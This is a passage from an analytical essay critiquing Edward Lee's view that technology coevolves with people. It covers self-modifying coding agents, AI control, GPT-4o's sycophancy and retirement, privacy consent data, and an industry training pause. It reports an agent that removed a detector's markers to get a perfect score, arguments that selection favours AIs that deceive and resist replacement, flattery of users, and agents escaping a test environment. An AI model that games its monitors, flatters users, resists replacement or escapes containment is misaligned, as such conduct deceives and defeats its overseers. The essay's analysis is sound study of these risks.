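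Lee said in 2020 that machines would not progress very rapidly if people stopped working on them, and he was thinking mainly of programming. That dependence has weakened, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Mumford wrote in May 2026 that AIs would probably join human coders in writing "their own updates". He calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that organisms pass on improvements acquired during their lives. The variation would still be directed, but increasingly by machines.

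Researchers had already built a small version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, describes a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software, including its own code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent uses a record of its failures to modify its own code, and the new agent joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. In a separate run, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. This is closer to Darwinian evolution than most of Lee's examples because it has a population, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

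It also produced a case relevant to his antibodies. The researchers asked the system to stop inventing results for tools it had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers' detector relied on. Selecting against the harm a detector finds can favor harm it misses, just as immune systems select for viruses that evade them.

The agents could rewrite only the code around the language model. The model came from a company and did not change, and the researchers chose the tests and paid for the computing. Machines in general still need people for chips, power and money, and these needs will probably last longer than the need for programmers. The most advanced chips require equipment that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes with parts from thousands of suppliers. Power stations need fuel and repairs. Machines may depend on people least for money, because a program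 that earns or steals it can pay people who do not know what they are working for.

Machines' dependence on people would also do little to protect us. Mumford describes cows and people as symbiotic because cows give people milk and people give cows shelter and opportunities to breed. People also decide how cows live and when they die. Machines that needed chip factories would have a reason to keep the factories' staff alive, but that alone would not give them a reason to treat humanity well.

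### Other conclusions from the same premise

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from much the same Darwinian premise as Lee but ends up alarmed. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution. He expects companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI to outcompete those that hold back, so the systems that spread will tend to be those that gain influence, deceive when it helps them and resist replacement. Lee expects people to weed out harmful variants, but Hendrycks thinks those who pause to do so will lose ground to their competitors.

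In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. They compare AI development to domestication, arguing that developers can select for obedience, even in a ruthless market, just as breeders selected for docility in dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

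This defends Lee's optimism better than his own argument does, but it works only to the extent that people deliberately make good choices about which variants to keep. Lee relies on deliberate choice when he says that people will suppress the next WannaCry, although he plays it down when he attacks digital creationism. The more the evolution of software resembles that of bacteria in the wild, the less reason he has to expect that the results will suit us.

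Lee often cites endosymbiosis, the theory that complex cells arose when one microbe took in another and the two became a single organism. In a 2025 article, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI might merge in a similar way, with people as components of something that AI coordinates. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarizes their article. A press release carried by idw, a German science news service, adds that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy".

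In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) described how selection could act on a person and an AI as a pair. Parents would pass their AI's algorithms to their children's devices, as they pass on genes. If some pairs left more descendants than others, those pairings would become common. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, the combined systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organization.

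Today's AI does not meet these conditions. Children get their assistants from companies rather than from their parents, and a company can update millions of copies overnight, which removes most of the differences between families that selection would need. Developers also replace their models many times within one human generation. If families did start handing down their own assistants, the result could be a true obligate symbiosis, but Lee might have the roles reversed. He compares the machines to the bacteria in our gut, while in Rainey and Hochberg's version people could end up in the bacteria's role.

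## What the critique implies for control, blame and regulation

Lee thinks that if technology coevolves with people, then most people misunderstand who controls it, who deserves blame for its harms and what laws can do. In *Are We Losing Control?* he says it is absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, so "we" would have to mean some smaller group, such as Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors or politicians. In 2024 he added the corporations that own the computers, and remarked that each possibility is worrying enough that even a "yes" might not reassure anyone.

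Lee thinks controlling technology is more like steering a car while the road map changes, with each turn creating new dead ends and loops, than like steering on a fixed network of roads. He doesn't see shutting computers down as a solution either, since people now depend on them for banking, transport and the distribution of goods. He concludes that people never had control and can only nudge technology, but adds that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker.

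A supertanker is an odd example, because it has a captain, a rudder and a destination, and most people would say the captain controls it. Lee's conclusion depends on a demanding sense of control, in which the person in charge must foresee the result. Engineers who build cyber-physical systems, as he does, usually require less. A car's cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the engine. It can do this on a hill its designer never saw. This kind of control needs a target, a way to measure the deviation from it, and a correction that works fast enough.

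By that standard, control comes in degrees and depends on what someone is trying to control. A company can usually withdraw or change one product. It has less control over its output as a whole, since it has to make things that people will buy and that rivals don't already make better. No company has much control over the whole course of a technology. Lee's point about the plug concerns that whole course, since shutting down every computer would be a catastrophe, though shutting down one program seldom is.

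### What Lee would have people do

Lee writes that under digital creationism, people blame unethical individuals for bad outcomes and expect regulation to constrain those who develop and sell technology. Under coevolution, bad outcomes happen because harmful technologies spread effectively. He therefore thinks it naive to expect that teaching engineers ethics will prevent bad outcomes. He is right that ethical engineers cannot guarantee good results, but unethical engineers might still do worse.

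Lee wants laws to deal with how people use technology as well as how companies design it. He argues that people and technology affect each other in a loop, so one can intervene anywhere in it. He told FUTURES Podcast "I don't think we've even tried" serious school courses on technology's place in culture. His example is Pokémon GO, a phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses pay its maker, Niantic, to put a creature nearby to attract customers. If more people knew this, Lee thinks, they would better understand the company's claim that the game has no advertising. He also suggests stronger laws against libel and hate speech. He expects little from outlawing particular technologies, and he warns that breaking up monopolies could make things worse by speeding up mutation.

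Kubes complains that Lee says how not to steer toward a good outcome, but not how to do it. That is a little harsh on the 2021 essay, which does make these suggestions. But Lee never says which uses of technology to penalize, how heavily, or how to tell whether the penalties are working. Readers can't work this out from coevolution either, because they can know that a feedback loop exists without knowing where intervening would have the most effect.

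### Laws as selection pressures

Lee argues against bans because evolutionary processes "do not yield easily to control". But a ban affects which variants of a technology survive, as the sea affects which designs of Breton fishing boat survive. So does a default setting, or a rule that makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Lee himself proposes to nudge technology with "incentives and penalties", and a ban is a severe penalty. It therefore does not follow from coevolution that bans fail. Smallpox evolved without anyone designing it, and vaccination had wiped it out by 1980. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although makers of refrigerators and spray cans around the world relied on them.

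Software is harder to ban than a refrigerant because people can copy it for free and hide the copies. Under Lee's theory, privacy laws may favor companies that are good at getting people to click "accept", just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Lawmakers should therefore expect companies to adapt, and should check what they do after a law passes.

Regulation also doesn't always assume that harm comes from somebody's bad decision, although Lee suggests that it does. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that it did not intend and took reasonable care to avoid. A judge can apply that rule without believing that anyone designed every aspect of the product.

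### Whether informed users give up privacy

More specifically, Lee says privacy laws fail because users "will choose to give up privacy" even if companies tell them explicitly that they will abuse their information. His evidence is that people accept privacy policies whose fine print effectively says this. But he also says that nobody reads the fine print, so their acceptance shows little about what informed people would choose.

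A change Apple made in April 2021 provided a better test. Until then, apps on its phones could follow a user's activity across other companies' apps unless the user found a setting and turned this off. Apple's new feature, App Tracking Transparency, made each app ask first, in a short message with one button to allow tracking and another to refuse. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) compares the periods before and after the change, using records of about 30 billion advertising slots a day. In the United States, the share of Apple advertising traffic that companies could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, where nothing had changed, it stayed at about 94%.

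The authors break down the figure for March 31, 2022, counting people in proportion to the ads their phones could show. Adults made up 93%, and 54% of those adults had not refused tracking for the whole phone. Apps asked 93% of the remainder, and 36% of the people they asked agreed:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Other companies' figures vary widely. SlashGear's *Ad Networks Were Right To Be Horrified By Apple's App Tracking Rules* gives early figures from the analytics firm Flurry, which found that 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide agreed. Much later, CMOtech UK gave AppsFlyer's averages of 47% for Germany and just under 51% for France, so even in France about half of users refused. Part of the difference may come from whom each firm counts. Balasubramanian explains in *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* that Flurry's refusals include people who had switched off all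 such requests and never saw the message.

Apple's wording also made people more likely to refuse. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either this message, which Apple requires for other companies' apps, or the one it uses for its own personalized ads. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the message for other companies' apps. In August 2026, Germany's competition authority found that Apple had favored its own apps, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. Apple agreed to change the message there, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it will remove a warning hand and the word "tracking". If less discouraging wording raised agreement from 36% to about 48%, and nothing else changed, the product above would rise only to about 23%.

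So Lee's claim does not hold for most of the people in these data. It may hold when people lose something by refusing. Apple doesn't let apps lock out users who refuse tracking, whereas *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) found that only 3.5% of the Android apps it examined offered a genuine choice to refuse, and some closed as soon as the user said no. Kraft and colleagues estimate that app publishers lost about a fifth of their advertising revenue from American Apple users, and many of those users might not have agreed to pay the difference.

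The case also suggests another reason privacy laws disappoint. Kraft and colleagues note that governments often enforce these laws late or not at all. Apple, by contrast, could enforce its rule from the first day by withholding the code number that identifies a phone to advertisers. Even Apple's enforcement was incomplete, because many apps could still collect enough details about a phone to recognize it.

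### Blaming the users

Lee holds that Facebook's users share the blame with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the software that made the distortion possible. If they had been happy to pay for social networking, he says, the design might have been entirely different. But Facebook was free from the start, and for most of its history users could not pay for an ad-free version. Its owner, Meta, introduced one in Europe in 2023, under pressure from regulators.

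Users' habits help select Facebook's features, but that alone doesn't mean they deserve much blame for what it becomes. Lee told FUTURES Podcast that holding an agent responsible requires assuming it can reason about what its actions will cause. By that test, a company that runs experiments on millions of people is far more responsible than a teenager who uses the resulting product. The company can also change the design for everyone, while each user can only put up with it or leave, and leaving may mean losing touch with friends.

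Lee spreads blame so widely that a company could use his argument as an excuse. He doesn't intend this, and blaming users as well doesn't reduce Zuckerberg's blame. A driver who speeds and a mechanic who neglected the brakes can both be fully to blame for a crash.

### GPT-4o

Users and managers both shaped GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI trained it partly by having it write answers, rating them, and adjusting it to make highly rated answers more likely. For an update in April 2025, the company added a rating based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users of ChatGPT, its chatbot. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main rating, which had kept flattery in check. The new version flattered users, validated their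 doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

Nobody at OpenAI had aimed at this, and the company's written principles discouraged it, which supports Lee's view that good intentions are not enough. But managers had chosen to use the clicks, and some expert testers had warned that the model "felt" slightly off. The ordinary users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI sided with them, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

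The testers' warning also bears on Lee's doubts about keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve what a machine does. He argues that machines are so good at influencing people that an approver may not restrain them. In this case the flattery won over the users in the trial, but at least some of the experts noticed a problem, and the safeguard failed because managers overruled them. An approver needs some independence from the machine and the authority to say no.

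OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company had failed to foresee how the update would behave, but it still had enough control to replace it for all its users within days.

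In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression and "wasn't just a tool for me". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. He said in a post, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology.

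GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But free users could not choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In Lee's terms, the users failed to save the model but got some of its traits into its successors.

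Some users kept campaigning. In October, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one supporter had asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers produced by training. He compared this to handing over a cooked dish but keeping the recipe. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o in their own programs, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that OpenAI will end that access too in January 2027. If OpenAI published the weights, it could no longer withdraw the model, even if a copy behaved badly.

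### Stopping a system and slowing a race

Besides stopping a chatbot, OpenAI has paused training that concerned much of its future output. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. On September 26, 2026, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

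They did not stop anyone else. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's rival Anthropic said that it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. A laboratory that stops for long risks losing customers and researchers to those that continue. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is Lee's best evidence about control, because a race can continue even when every company in it can stop its own systems and may want everyone to slow down.

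The leaders did try to act together. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for laboratories to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They allege that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain competition, and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

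Lee's worry about breaking up monopolies has some merit here, because four companies can agree on a slowdown more easily than forty can. The plaintiffs worry that such an agreement would leave safety to a few powerful companies acting in their own interest.

Antitrust law also shows why the race is poor evidence that nobody could ever have control. Legislators made the rules that discourage competitors from slowing down together, and they could make an exception or impose the same limit on every company. In his essay, Amodei asked the American government to mediate the laboratories' discussions "or at least enable" them. But an American law would not bind laboratories in China, and OpenAI has called for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.
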